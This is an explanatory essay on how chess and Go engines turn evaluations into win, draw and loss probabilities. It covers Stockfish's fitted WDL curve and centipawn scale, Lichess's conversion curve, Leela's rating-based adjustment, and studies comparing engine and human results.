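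According to KataGo's documentation, later versions of the network also predict averages of the search's values over roughly the next 6, 16 and 50 turns. For the shortest period, the network also predicts its own error, measured as the squared difference between its forecast and the average the search later produces. The search then gives less weight to evaluations with a large predicted error. The predicted error is low in calm positions, jumps when a fight breaks out, and falls once the fight is settled. Together with another change to the search, this made KataGo about 75 rating points stronger, enough to score about 61% against the previous version.

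The error output estimates how far the value is likely to move within a few turns, and its targets come from KataGo's searches, not from finished games. It is not a margin of error for the game's result, since a calibrated forecast of 70% already allows for the three games in ten that the favorite loses. Testing the error output would require a separate comparison of predicted and actual squared errors.

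### Search scores as training targets

A developer can also train a network to predict a search's value estimate for a position, usually written q, instead of the game's result, z. *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (Cyanogenoid, 2018), a post by one of Leela's developers, compares the search to a teacher and the network to a student. A search of 800 positions combines many network outputs, so its estimate should be more accurate than any one of them and can serve as a training target for the same network. The estimate also varies less than the result of a single game. But it depends on that network's outputs, so any mistake the search fails to correct goes back into the training data. The post therefore recommends a mixture of q and z, partly to prevent a feedback loop towards "nonsensical values".

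Stockfish's network, known as NNUE, learned from search scores from the start. It is small and runs fast enough for an engine that evaluates millions of positions per second. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the first version in 2020 learned from evaluations of millions of positions after a moderate-depth search. For version 14, the developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish.

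The training program can mix search scores with results. Sobczyk (2022), in *Basic training procedure (train.py)*, explains that a setting called lambda controls the mixture: 1 uses only the score and 0 uses only the result. The program first converts scores to expected scores, so the target is

target = λ × (expected score from the search) + (1 − λ) × (result as 1, ½ or 0)

If λ is 0.7, the search gives White an expected score of 0.80, and the game ends in a draw, the target is 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. Xu (2023), in *Dev Builds » 20230123-0601*, trained a new default network on Leela data with λ starting at 1.0 and ending at 0.7, so game results had no weight at the beginning and 30% at the end. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230425-0619* (2023) records the same two values three months later. The weighting may have changed since, because the developers still replace the network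 regularly, including in August 2026 (tony, 2026, *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620*).

If the search scores are calibrated for the same games, mixing them with results doesn't change the average target and makes the target less noisy. If the scores are five percentage points too high, a λ of 0.7 makes the average target 3.5 points too high. Results cause a different problem when they come from games with random moves. In the forum thread *Leela data publicly available for use*, an engine developer reports that a λ of 0.7 had worked best on another data set, but that networks trained on Leela's data were weaker. Ignoring the results reduced the gap to 20 rating points. The developer suspected the random moves, but acknowledged that the experiment had several flaws.

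Other training choices affect whether the output can be read as a probability. Sobczyk describes an optional filter that sometimes skips positions whose score disagrees with the game's result. The filter improves play with some data sets. Suppose White wins 80 of 100 games from positions with a forecast of 80%, and the filter drops half of the 20 losses. White now wins 80 of the remaining 90, or 89%, so a network trained on these results would be overconfident. The program also lets developers raise the error to a power other than two. With a power of 2.5, the best forecast for a position that White wins 90% of the time and otherwise loses is 81%. Stockfish's developers judge a network by how well it plays, and either choice could improve play without making the probabilities accurate.

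### The value before and after search

The network's output for a position is called the raw value. Users normally see the result of a search, which combines the raw values of many later positions. AlphaZero's search averages them. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel in a large average, whereas minimax carries the largest errors up to the current position.

Averaging creates a different error. If a search sends 90 simulations through a move worth 0.8 and 10 through one worth 0.3, the average is 0.75, although a player who chooses the better move has an expected score of 0.8. The gap usually shrinks as the search runs longer and concentrates on the better move.

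Raw values also have persistent errors that search can find. KataGo's documentation gives the example of a sequence of moves that the network rates too highly every time, although it turns out badly a few moves later. KataGo measures the difference between each position's raw value and the average value of the positions below it in the search tree. It groups these differences by the last two moves and the pattern of stones around the latest one, then subtracts 35% of each group's average error from the raw values in that group. This correction added 30 to 60 rating points.

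Developers of chess engines like Stockfish deliberately train the network's raw value on only some kinds of position. Stockfish's trainer normally skips positions in which the best move is a capture. For Chinese chess, Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, similarly dropped every position with a check, and any position whose value changed by more than 60 centipawns after a search of captures or more than 70 after a full search. A network trained this way has little basis for judging a position in the middle of an exchange. The search can compensate by playing out the captures before it calls the network, but someone who reads the raw value directly doesn't get this correction.

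The two values can differ even when both are calibrated. For example, the raw network might resemble forecaster A from the previous section, who gave every position 60%, and the search might resemble forecaster B, who gave the true 90% and 30%. The search would then have better resolution. The raw value can also be calibrated while the search value is overconfident.

AlphaZero's raw value forecasts the result if both sides keep playing as they did in training, with 800 simulations per move and some random moves. A search of a million positions looks further ahead, but it still relies on these forecasts except where it reaches the end of the game. Its estimate for a winning position may therefore be too low when both sides take longer over each move and don't play random moves.

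A tester can check both the raw value and the searched value by recording them for each position, playing the games to the end under fixed conditions, and drawing a separate reliability diagram for each value. The search length also has to be fixed, because values from 800 simulations and from 80,000 are different forecasts of the same games, and good calibration at one length doesn't show that the other is well calibrated.

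## How Stockfish fits a curve from score to result

Stockfish's network gives each position a single number, so its developers need a curve to turn the engine score into win, draw and loss probabilities. They fit the curve to millions of self-play games and also use it to define the centipawn.

### Why the pawn stopped working as a unit

Until 2020, Stockfish's evaluation was a handwritten formula with a parameter for the value of a pawn, set to 208 internal units in the endgame. Stockfish divided its score by 208 to display it in pawns. The neural network added in August 2020 has no such parameter. Retraining it can make all its scores larger or smaller without changing which move looks best, so dividing by 208 no longer gave a number with a fixed meaning.

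Stockfish developer Joost VandeVondele described the effect in a November 2022 note, reprinted in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221105-0815* (2022), a page from a site that tests each development version of Stockfish. He reported that Stockfish won half its games against itself at a displayed score of 113 centipawns in June 2020, 115 a year later, 134 in April 2022 and 167 in July 2022. A displayed score of 134 centipawns therefore meant a better than even chance of winning in 2020, an even chance in April 2022, and a worse than even chance three months later.

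VandeVondele's change replaced 208 with the internal score at which Stockfish wins half its games. According to the release notes for Stockfish 15.1, the first release with the new convention, displayed scores became slightly lower. The change affected only the display, not Stockfish's moves. But the developers now had to remeasure the constant whenever the engine changed.

Very high scores don't follow this convention. Since version 16, Stockfish has displayed a score near 200 pawns when it finds a forced way to reach a position that is won according to a tablebase, a database of solved endgames. It subtracts a centipawn from 200 for each half-move needed to get there, so 199.50 means that the won position is 25 moves away.

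### Two thresholds and a spread

Let v be the engine score in internal units. The model is:

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp((a − v)/b))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + exp((a + v)/b))

P(draw) = 1 − P(win) − P(loss)

The formula for a loss is the formula for a win with −v in place of v, so both players get consistent forecasts. Suppose the rest of the game adds a random amount to v. The player wins if the total ends up above a, loses if it ends up below −a, and draws otherwise. So a is the advantage needed to win, and b controls how large the random amounts tend to be. jdart and Shawul, in *tuning via maximizing likelihood*, use the same construction to tune an engine's evaluation, with an extra term for the advantage of being the side to move.

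Both a and b depend on how much material is left, because the same score is worth more early in the game. The first version of the curve, from July 2020, used the number of half-moves played instead. Its developers explained in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200701-0533* (2020) that a score of +1 is more likely to lead to a win in the early middlegame than in a late endgame. They switched to material in 2024. Material can be counted in any position, even one from a puzzle book that has no move number.

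The count covers both sides and uses the traditional values, from 1 for a pawn to 9 for a queen. A game starts at 78. If each side has lost its queen and one pawn, the count is 58, which the developers use as their reference point. With x as the material count divided by 58, the curve of September 2026 has these parameters:

a = 415.235 − 340.711x + 372.352x² − 142.721x³

b = 69.639 − 30.578x + 15.613x² + 5.938x³

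At a count of 58, x is 1, so a and b are each the sum of their coefficients, giving a ≈ 304 and b ≈ 61. The displayed score in centipawns is 100 × v/a. When v equals a, the exponent in the first formula is zero, so the chance of winning is one half.

| Displayed score | Engine score v | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0 | 0.7% | 98.7% | 0.7% | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 152 | 7.5% | 92.4% | 0.05% | 0.54 |
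| 1.00 | 304 | 50% | 50% | 0.004% | 0.75 |
| 1.50 | 456 | 92.5% | 7.5% | under 0.001% | 0.96 |
| 2.00 | 608 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.001% | 0.997 |

When Stockfish is ahead by 0.5 pawns, it draws more than nine games in ten. Its chance of winning climbs by 85 percentage points as its advantage grows from 0.5 to 1.5 pawns, a far steeper rise than on Lichess's curve for human players.

Material has a moderate effect. An engine score of 300 means a 56% chance of winning with all the pieces on the board, 48% at a material count of 58, and 33% at a count of 17, the lowest count in the fitted data. Stockfish displays that score as 1.06, 0.99 and 0.87, respectively. Because the parameter *a* varies with material, a displayed score of 1.00 means a 50% chance of winning at every count. In the earlier version, which was based on move numbers, that was true only at move 32.

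Other scores keep their meaning less well. A displayed half pawn gives a 12% chance of winning with a full board and 6% at a count of 17, because b changes relative to a. The difference can be much larger between engines. Solving the two formulas for v/a gives

v/a = (ln(1/L − 1) − ln(1/W − 1)) / (ln(1/L − 1) + ln(1/W − 1))

where W and L are the probabilities of a win and a loss. Any engine that forecasts both can use this formula to display centipawns. Leela's sample forecast, with its 32.4% chance of a draw, comes out at +0.38. But when Stockfish displays +0.38 at a count of 58, it forecasts about 4% wins and 96% draws. Two engines can therefore agree on the centipawns and disagree completely about how often the game will be drawn.

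### Two million games

The games come from Fishtest, where volunteers lend their computers so that developers can test each proposed change to Stockfish. These tests produce millions of games, and the engines record their scores as they play, so developers don't need to collect extra data for the curve.

Robert Nürnberg, the developer who usually updates the curve, published the log of the latest fit with the change, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026). The fit uses 109,147,283 positions from 2,046,412 games, played by versions of Stockfish dated between 19 and 29 August 2026. Each game supplies about 53 positions on average, and these share a result, so the data contains far less independent evidence than 109 million unrelated positions would.

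The curve describes only the results of games that pass the filters. Nürnberg kept only games between versions within five points of each other on a normalised Elo rating scale. The games also have to use a time control of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, and a 2024 note, Next Chess Move's *Tweak and update the WDL model*, adds that each engine must run on a single processor thread.

All the games start from openings that give one side a clear advantage. Stockfish's developers explain that top engines draw almost every game from a balanced opening, so those games would provide few wins or losses for fitting the curve. In the September data, 50.3% of the positions came from drawn games, 24.4% from wins and 25.2% from losses. These percentages depend on the choice of openings, so they don't show how often Stockfish draws from the normal starting position. The curve is less sensitive to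 that choice because it estimates the result separately for each score. It could still be slightly wrong for balanced openings if an advantage from the opening is easier or harder to convert into a win than an equal advantage from a mistake.

The fitting program counts how many positions had each combination of result, material and score. It then adjusts the eight coefficients of the two polynomials until an objective function stops improving. In September, the function's final value was 0.3550.

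The log doesn't define the objective function, but according to an earlier note, Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240121-1145* (2024), the developers began in January 2024 to choose the coefficients that make the observed results most probable. That is the same as minimising log loss, so 0.355 is almost certainly the average log loss per position. The value is also plausible given the curve's own forecasts. At a count of 58, they imply an expected log loss of about 0.08 for a score of zero, 0.27 for half a pawn and 0.69 for a full pawn, and an average over all kinds of position should fall somewhere in that range.

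For comparison, a forecaster who gave the overall frequencies of 24.4%, 50.3% and 25.2% for every position would have a log loss of 1.04. Using Stockfish's score and the material count cuts that by about two-thirds, which raises the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual results from 35% to 70%.

Most of this improvement is resolution, which comes from Stockfish's evaluation and search, not from the curve. The 0.355 figure doesn't show how well the curve is calibrated. Comparing it with the 0.365 of March 2025, reported in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250329-1054* (2025), doesn't help, because the two fits used different games. A reliability diagram for each range of material would test calibration more directly. The developers called the fit "quite good" in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210628-1913* (2021), but gave no calibration error.

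### A scale that moves

The developers refit the curve every few months. Each time, they report a constant, which is the engine score displayed as 1.00 at the reference point.

| Refit | Constant before | Constant after |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 328 | 345 |
| Later in 2024 | 329 | 368 |
| March 2025 | 372 | 377 |
| January 2026 | 377 | 385 |
| September 2026 | 385 | 304 |

Some of these changes come from the fitting method, not the engine. The January 2024 constant is for move 32, while the later ones are for a material count of 58, so they are not directly comparable. The January 2024 update also corrected an error that had shifted the curve by eight moves. After that, the constant rose slowly, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) describes the increase to 385 as moderate.

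The value of v that gives a 50% chance of winning then fell by 21%, so a score that Stockfish had displayed as roughly 78 centipawns became 100. Users of the development versions from late August had been seeing scores on an outdated scale. At a count of 58, a displayed score of +1.00 meant that v was 385, which the new curve gives a 79% chance of winning instead of 50%. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) shows that the developers refitted the curve four days before they released Stockfish 19, so the problem didn't reach most users.

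The constant could fall either because Stockfish has become better at winning with a small advantage or because its network is giving the same positions smaller scores. The second explanation fits the data better. If Stockfish had become much better at converting small advantages, fewer games should have ended in draws. But the share of positions from drawn games barely changed, from 50.6% in March 2025 to 50.3% in September 2026, with openings from the same family of books.

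The obvious possible cause is the network that the developers introduced on 19 August. They had trained it with a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights. The first Stockfish version in the September fit dates from 28 minutes later, so all the fitted games used the new network or a later one. According to tony, the developer who introduced it, the new network was slower but evaluated positions better, and fewer of its internal values were zero. However, tony's note doesn't mention the size of the scores.

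The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the previous fit was seven months old. In the meantime, the developers had changed the network's design in February (Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260204-1726*, 2026) and again in April (*Dev Builds » 20260402-1832*, 2026). In May they replaced the main network (match results in *Dev Builds » 20260504-0642*, 2026) and removed a smaller second network the same day. The release notes for Stockfish 19 list another new design, new training techniques, and hundreds of billions of training positions scored by a strong Leela network. Any of these changes could have altered the scale, so the network of 19 August may have caused all, part or none of the drop.

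This would be easy to test by running the versions from just before and just after the change on the same few thousand positions and comparing the engine scores. If the new scores were about 21% smaller, the network would be the cause.

An earlier case shows that a new network does not always change the scale much. For most of its neural network's first year, Stockfish used a curve fitted to games from before the network, until the developers refitted it in June 2021. By VandeVondele's figures, the score needed for a 50% chance of winning had risen by only two centipawns, though the developers had to check to know this.

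### Endgames below the minimum

The fit excludes positions with a material count below 17. A rook and four pawns against a rook and three pawns has a count of exactly 17, so the data leaves out many common endgames, such as a rook and pawn against a rook. For positions below 17, Stockfish uses the values of a and b at 17.

The minimum used to be 10. The developers raised it in 2024 because including sparse endgames made the curve less accurate for positions with more material. A cubic polynomial has only four coefficients to fit every count from the minimum to 78. If the endgames require a sharp bend at the low end, fitting that bend makes the polynomial less accurate elsewhere. A more flexible curve, or a separate one for endgames, would avoid this problem but add parameters to fit and maintain.

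### Games that stop early

Testers often save time by ending a game once the result looks certain, which is called adjudication. Michel and Alayan (2020) discussed the curve in *Stockfish has included WDL stats in engine output*, a week after its introduction. Alayan pointed out that Fishtest counted a game as won once the score had stayed at 400 centipawns for a few half-moves, even though some of those games would have ended in a draw. A score of 400 centipawns from mid-2020 is about 3.5 pawns in today's units.

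Some testers also adjudicate draws. In its matches, Next Chess Move (2024) declares a game drawn if the scores stay within 5 centipawns of zero for eight moves in a row, from move 34 onwards. It declares an engine the loser once its score has been at least 600 centipawns below zero for three moves. These matches are not part of the fitted data.

With adjudication, the engine's score decides some of the results that the curve is supposed to test it against. In a fortress, for example, the weaker side has a defensive set-up that can't be broken through, however much material the stronger side has. Stockfish may score such a position at +5 for fifty moves, even though the game would be drawn if it continued. Under a rule like Fishtest's, the testers record a win, and the fit treats the engine's mistake as a correct forecast. The developers found such a mistake in a test game in May 2026 and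 traced it to the small network, which handled all positions with a large material difference (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260504-0632*, 2026).

Adjudication does little harm near the middle of the curve. Suppose 1,000 games pass through a displayed score of 1.00 and testers record 500 of them as wins. If ten of those would have been drawn, the true chance of winning is 49%, not 50%. The same rate of error matters much more at the extremes. At 3.5 pawns and a count of 58, the curve puts the stronger side's chance of not winning at about four in a million. That figure is unreliable, because stopping games at this point hides how often the weaker side would have avoided losing. At a score of zero, the curve predicts a winner in 1.3% of games. If testers adjudicate draws and one in a hundred of these games would otherwise have had a winner, the true figure is about 2.3%.

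Testers could measure the problem by playing out a random sample of the adjudicated games and counting how many end with a different result from the adjudicated one. The sample would need to be large because the errors that matter most are rare.

### One curve for many positions

The model treats all positions with the same score and material count alike. Say half the positions at a displayed 1.00 are open ones that Stockfish wins 80% of the time, and the other half are blocked ones that it wins 20% of the time and otherwise draws. The curve gives 50% to both. Like forecaster A's 60% in the earlier example, this estimate is right on average but off by 30 points for every position. Changing a and b can't help, because the curve doesn't depend on whether a position is open or blocked.

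A position with only the two kings is an extreme example, because neither side can win. In 2020, a forum user noticed that Stockfish still gave White some chance of winning such a position. Another user explained that the curve used only the score and the number of half-moves, and that Stockfish had won and lost many games after scoring a position as 0.00 late in the game. The curve of September 2026 still gives each side a 0.4% chance of winning, assuming Stockfish applies the values for a material count of 17.

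Michel argued that such results follow from the definition of the forecast. Stockfish's probability is the share of wins among positions in a given collection that share certain features, so it depends on both the collection and the features. Sensible additions, such as a tablebase result or whether the bishops stand on squares of opposite colours, would make the forecasts more specific. But each new feature divides the data into smaller groups, and Michel saw no natural point at which to stop adding them.

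The alternative is to define the probability for one position, as the share of games Stockfish wins when it plays against itself from there. Its play has to vary between games, or it would keep repeating the same one. Alayan suggested running Stockfish on several threads, which varies its play slightly without weakening it, but thought this would take far too much computing time. At Fishtest's time control, a 60-move game takes up to 3.2 minutes, so 1,000 games played one after another would take up to about 53 hours. The estimate for that one position would still have a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points.

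## Whose games the probability describes

When an engine displays +1.00, Lichess gives the side ahead an expected score of 59%, while Stockfish's own curve gives 75%. Both figures can be right because Lichess's curve describes games between people, while Stockfish's describes games between nearly identical versions of Stockfish.

### One score, two curves

Lichess uses a logistic curve with a single coefficient:

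expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × centipawns))

At 100 centipawns, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^(−0.368)), or 0.591. Lichess labels this result "Win%", but it has to be an expected score, with each draw counted as half a win. The formula gives both sides 50% at an evaluation of zero, so if these were win probabilities, the probability of a draw would be zero.

For Stockfish, let m be the displayed score in pawns and s the spread b divided by a, so that both are in units of the score that wins half the games. The formulas from the previous section become

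P(win) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 − m)/s))

P(loss) = 1 / (1 + e^((1 + m)/s))

In the September 2026 log that Next Chess Move reprints, s is 0.199 at the reference material count. The formulas put Stockfish's expected score at 0.75 when m = 1, with half the games won and almost all the others drawn.

Grandmasters fall between the two, at least for advantages of a pawn or more. *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation* fits Lichess's formula to their classical games and obtains a coefficient of 0.007545, about twice Lichess's own.

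| Displayed score | Lichess's curve | Grandmasters | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 55% | 59% | 54% |
| 1.00 | 59% | 68% | 75% |
| 2.00 | 68% | 82% | 99.7% |
| 3.00 | 75% | 91% | over 99.9% |

On Lichess's curve, a player needs a three-pawn lead to reach the expected score that Stockfish has with a one-pawn lead. But with a half-pawn lead, Stockfish's expected score is the lowest of the three curves, because Stockfish defends slightly worse positions so well that most of those games end in draws. People make more mistakes later in the game, and a half-pawn lead makes it a little more likely that the other side's mistakes decide the result. The Lichess and Stockfish curves cross at about 0.57 pawns, so stretching one of them horizontally can't turn it into the other.

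### How the human curves were made

*Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022), a page by the developer who fitted Lichess's curve, describes the sample used. The developer started from the 87 million games played on the site in June 2022 and kept those in which both players were rated at least 2300 and the time control was eight minutes or longer. Games that ended early or by a loss on time were dropped, which left 75,000 data points. Lichess had previously used a curve drawn up by hand.

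Lichess applies the curve to everyone who analyses a game there, including beginners and people playing with three minutes each. Excluding losses on time also removes a common way of losing a winning position. Stronger players convert advantages more reliably and players short of time blunder more, so the developer later tried separate fits for different ratings and time controls. Lichess's published formula still uses one coefficient for all of them.

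A user asked about the gap between the two curves on the site's forum. A reply in *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* said that the centipawns are the same and only the games differ. That is mostly right, but Stockfish changed its centipawn in November 2022, five months after the games in the sample were played. If the published coefficient dates from this sample and Lichess was running a version released between April and July 2022, VandeVondele's figures imply that 100 of today's centipawns equal 134 to 167 old ones. The curve should then give 62% to 65%, not 59%. The same correction would explain between a third and two-thirds of the difference between Lichess's coefficient and the grandmasters'.

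Changing the coefficient isn't always enough. The logistic curve fitted to grandmaster games overestimates their results at advantages of three pawns or more, so its author switched to a curve based on the arctangent, which approaches 100% more slowly. *Value and Points Expectation* (2025), a set of University at Buffalo course notes, shows a similar effect in over 100,000 positions from games between players rated within ten points of 2000. The best-fitting curve levels off at about 2.5% and 97.5% instead of 0% and 100%. Even players in hopeless positions won about one game in 40, drew about one in 20, or had a mix of wins and draws worth the same score.

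The course notes also explain that this makes comparing players awkward, because the curve that predicts results from a rating difference is about the same at every level, but the slope of the curve from engine score to expected score depends on how strong the players are. A common scale for all engines and players therefore raises the question "whose win expectation will you use?"

### How Leela adjusts its forecast

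Since version 0.30, users have been able to adjust Leela's win, draw and loss probabilities for other players by entering a rating and a rating difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters* lists the default rating as 0, which leaves the network's forecast unchanged.

The ratings refer to rapid or blitz games, and the Leela Chess Zero project suggests adding 50 points for each doubling of thinking time. Going from 15 minutes to 120 is three doublings, so for a player rated 2700 the user would enter 2850. The user also has to enter the network's predicted draw rate for the starting position, because networks differ. This rate was about 58% for the strongest networks when the feature came out.

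The mathematics resembles Stockfish's. Solving the two formulas above for m and s gives an advantage and a spread for any forecast of W, D and L. The advantage m is the centipawn formula from the previous section, and Leela now displays it by default, so +1.00 means a 50% chance of winning in both engines. The spread is

s = 2 / (ln(1/W − 1) + ln(1/L − 1)) = 2 / ln(1 + D/(WL))

In *WDL contempt of Lc0 is inversely proportional to (drawelo)^2*, Ajedrecista traces the first form to rating formulas that chess programmers have long used. In those formulas, each game has a draw margin in rating points, and s is about 174 divided by that margin. The second form follows from a simplification that Oliver Roese posted in reply.

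In an even position, W and L both equal (1 − D)/2, and the spread simplifies to

s = 1 / ln((1 + D)/(1 − D))

A draw rate of 58% gives s = 0.755, and Stockfish's 98.7% gives the 0.199 used above. Simulating players who would draw only 40% of games from the starting position requires s = 1.18, which is 1.56 times the value for 58%. Leela's documentation describes the rescaling as relative to the reference draw rate, which is consistent with multiplying s by the same factor in every position and leaving m unchanged.

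Suppose the network forecasts 30% wins, 60% draws and 10% losses. Then D/(WL) is 20, s is 0.657 and m is 0.44. This reconstruction gives the following forecasts for different players:

| Draw rate from the starting position | Win | Draw | Loss | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36.8% | 43.5% | 19.7% | 0.585 |
| 58% (no adjustment) | 30.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% | 0.600 |
| 80% | 19.7% | 77.8% | 2.5% | 0.586 |

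All three rows have the same displayed score of +0.44, but the expected score is highest in the middle row. Weaker players make enough mistakes to outweigh a small advantage, and stronger players defend well enough to draw. This is also why the Lichess and Stockfish curves cross.

A wrong reference draw rate shifts the forecasts. The default is 50%. If a user left it there with a network whose correct rate is 58%, and wanted forecasts for players who draw 40% of games from the starting position, the forecasts would instead be for players who draw 47%.

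### Adjusting for a stronger opponent

A setting called contempt applies the rating difference, and is named after the old practice of making an engine avoid draws against opponents it should beat. Sadler's *setting up wdl contempt for leela in nibbler* describes the typical use, in which a player with White faces someone rated 400 points lower and asks Leela for openings with the best winning chances.

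The adjustment depends on how sharp the position is, meaning how easily either side could go wrong. ChessEngineLab's *Evaluating Sharpness using LC0's WDL* uses a measure of sharpness that a Leela developer took from the contempt feature. This measure equals s², so contempt appears to shift m by a multiple of s². That makes sense if each remaining chance of a mistake gives the stronger player a small gain on average, because doubling the number of chances then doubles both the expected gain and the variance of the result, which is proportional to s².

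ChessEngineLab compares two positions that Stockfish scores at about −0.5. In the first, from a 2021 game between Fabiano Caruana and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, White is a piece and three pawns down, but Black's pieces are badly undeveloped. The first position has a sharpness of 1.8 and the second 0.14. If m is −0.5 in both, White's chances of a win, draw and loss are 25%, 35% and 41% in the first and 2%, 77% and 21% in the second. The same rating difference would shift m about 13 times as far in the first, so the stronger player should prefer it.

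*Using LC0's WDL to Analyze Games* tries the settings on one game. Setting the rating to 2800 lowered the forecast draw rate but hardly changed the shape of the graph. Giving Black a 100-point rating advantage then raised Black's winning chances. Both changes are in the right direction, but they don't test the forecasts against results. That would require a reliability diagram drawn from many games between 2800- and 2700-rated players.

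The adjustment also doesn't change the strength of the search. Leela's developers warn that the engine still finds combinations beyond the simulated players' ability. If White is winning only because of a ten-move combination, Leela will find the combination and forecast a likely win, even with the rating set to 1500. Widening the spread makes the forecast less extreme, but by the same amount whether the winning move is obvious or almost impossible for a person to see.

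### Positions that are equal only for engines

People's results can differ systematically between positions that an engine scores as equal. In *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, Park (2026) looked for such differences in opening positions from games people played on Lichess in October 2025. Park kept positions that occurred at least 1,000 times in the first half of the month and that Stockfish 18 scored within 10 centipawns of zero in a deep search, provided the score was stable as the search deepened. That left 1,661 positions, which occurred 16.1 million times in 9 million games.

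Park fitted a model to allow for positions in which White was usually the stronger player. It predicts White's score from the rating difference, the players' level and the time control, but not the position. When the ratings are equal, it predicts a score of 51.5% for White in blitz and 50.5% in long games. A position's skew is the average difference between White's actual and predicted scores.

With 1,661 positions, chance alone would produce some large skews. To test for this, Park randomly divided the accounts into two groups and kept only games between players in the same group, which left about half the occurrences. Each position then had two skews, one from each group. Park also subtracted the average skew of each opening family, so that a generally favourable opening couldn't make the two skews agree.

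The slope relating the second group's skews to the first's was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 0.74. A slope of zero would mean the skews were noise. When Park shuffled the second group's skews among positions of the same opening family, none of 1,000 shuffles gave a slope as high. Chance errors in the first group's skews lower the slope. Park estimates that 65.5% of the variation in those skews is real. Dividing 0.69 by 0.655 to correct for the errors gives about 1.05, so the underlying skews could be the same in both groups.

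The pattern also held in June 2026, with a slope of 1.01 in games between accounts that were absent from the October analysis. The exact slope depends on which positions and games are included. Five of Park's checks changed it by more than the preset limit of 0.05, but the effect remained in all five.

The skews are small, with a median of about two percentage points of White's score, and they favour White in some positions and Black in others. Only 71 positions had a skew of at least five points in the same direction in both groups, and only four had one of at least ten. If every skew were two points, knowing them all would lower a forecaster's average squared error by 0.0004, from roughly 0.24. For most positions, then, ignoring the skew barely reduces a forecast's accuracy.

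People think longer when they play the side with the worse results. In positions with a large, repeatable skew, they spent an average of 4.2 seconds on their next move, compared with 2.5 seconds for players on the other side, after adjusting for time control and move number. This suggests that the skew may arise because the disfavoured side has harder decisions to make, even though the position is balanced under perfect play.

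Selection could also produce part of the skew. People choose their openings, and those who choose a particular line may play it better than their rating suggests. Subtracting the average for each opening family removes only some of this effect. The skew therefore describes a position as played by the people who reach it. It can still be used to forecast more Lichess games from the same positions, but testing whether switching to an opening would improve a player's results requires an experiment that assigns positions at random, which Park has planned.

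Stockfish and people also differ in how often they draw. In Park's games, 4% to 6% ended in draws, depending on the players' level. With all the pieces on the board and a score of zero, Stockfish's curve gives a 96% chance of a draw. The expected score is about one half in both cases.

### Converting the same advantage

The human and engine curves may differ because Stockfish is much stronger than the human players. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, compared an engine and people with similar ratings. The engine was Stockfish set to a rating of 1500, where it plays some inferior moves at random by design, and the people had Lichess ratings between 1500 and 1520.

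Keren first recalibrated Stockfish's expected score by fitting a non-decreasing curve for each move number to the results of games between two weakened engines. The table shows the average number of points White scored after reaching a given recalibrated expected score.

| Expected score | Engine, move 15 | People, move 15 | Gap, move 15 | Engine, move 30 | People, move 30 | Gap, move 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
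| 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.08 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

People scored 0.08 less than the engine on average, and the gap grew with the advantage. When the expected score at move 30 was 0.75, the engine scored 0.31 above an even result and people scored 0.14 above it. Keren attributes the gap to people's calculation errors and time pressure.

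The engine's own results don't exactly match the expected scores either. At move 15 it scored 0.67 where the forecast was 0.75, so people's scores should be compared with the engine's rather than with the forecast. A Stockfish setting of 1500 and a Lichess rating of 1500 also come from different rating systems. The people may just have been weaker, and weaker players convert advantages less often, even against equally weak opponents. Keren's table can't separate this explanation from a difference in the kinds of mistakes that people and engines make. Either way, a forecast calibrated on the engine's games would be overconfident for these people.

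### Forecasts that take the rating as an input

Developers can give a network the players' ratings from the start instead of adjusting an engine's forecast afterwards. Park cites Maia-3 and Allie, two networks trained on human games to predict which move a player of a given strength will make. Allie also predicts how long the player will think. KataGo's optional human network makes similar predictions for Go and also forecasts the result.

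A model that predicts moves can also forecast results. A program can play out a position a thousand times, using the model to choose moves for both players at their actual ratings, and count the wins. Unlike Leela's adjustment, this would take into account that a 1500-rated player usually misses a ten-move combination. But a model can predict individual moves well and still forecast results badly. If it underestimates the chance of a serious blunder by half a percentage point per move, then over 40 moves the simulations will leave out about one such blunder in every five games. Even a model that predicts moves accurately therefore needs a reliability diagram of results, drawn separately for each range of ratings.

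Park's baseline is a simpler forecast that also takes ratings into account. On accounts that Park had not used to fit it, its average error was only 0.0002, and its predictions stayed close to the observed scores across rating differences and time controls. The forecast does not use the board position, so it can be well calibrated for the opening positions in the study but cannot distinguish a winning position from a losing one.

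### What a new curve can repair

Refitting a curve corrects errors that are the same for all positions with the same score. It can make Lichess's curve steeper for grandmasters, adjust for a change in Stockfish's centipawn, or lower the curve's maximum for players who sometimes lose winning positions. It can also correct the overconfidence from applying engine results to weaker players. Process reward models have the same problem when they score the work of weaker solvers. A curve with one or two coefficients needs only a few thousand games from the new population.

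A curve that rises with the engine's score can't correct the order of the positions. Suppose Stockfish scores one position at +0.05 for White and another at −0.05, but in games between people White scores 45% from the first and 55% from the second. The curve would still give the first position the higher forecast. Park's results suggest that reversals this large are rare among popular openings. Correcting them requires information about the position that the score doesn't contain.

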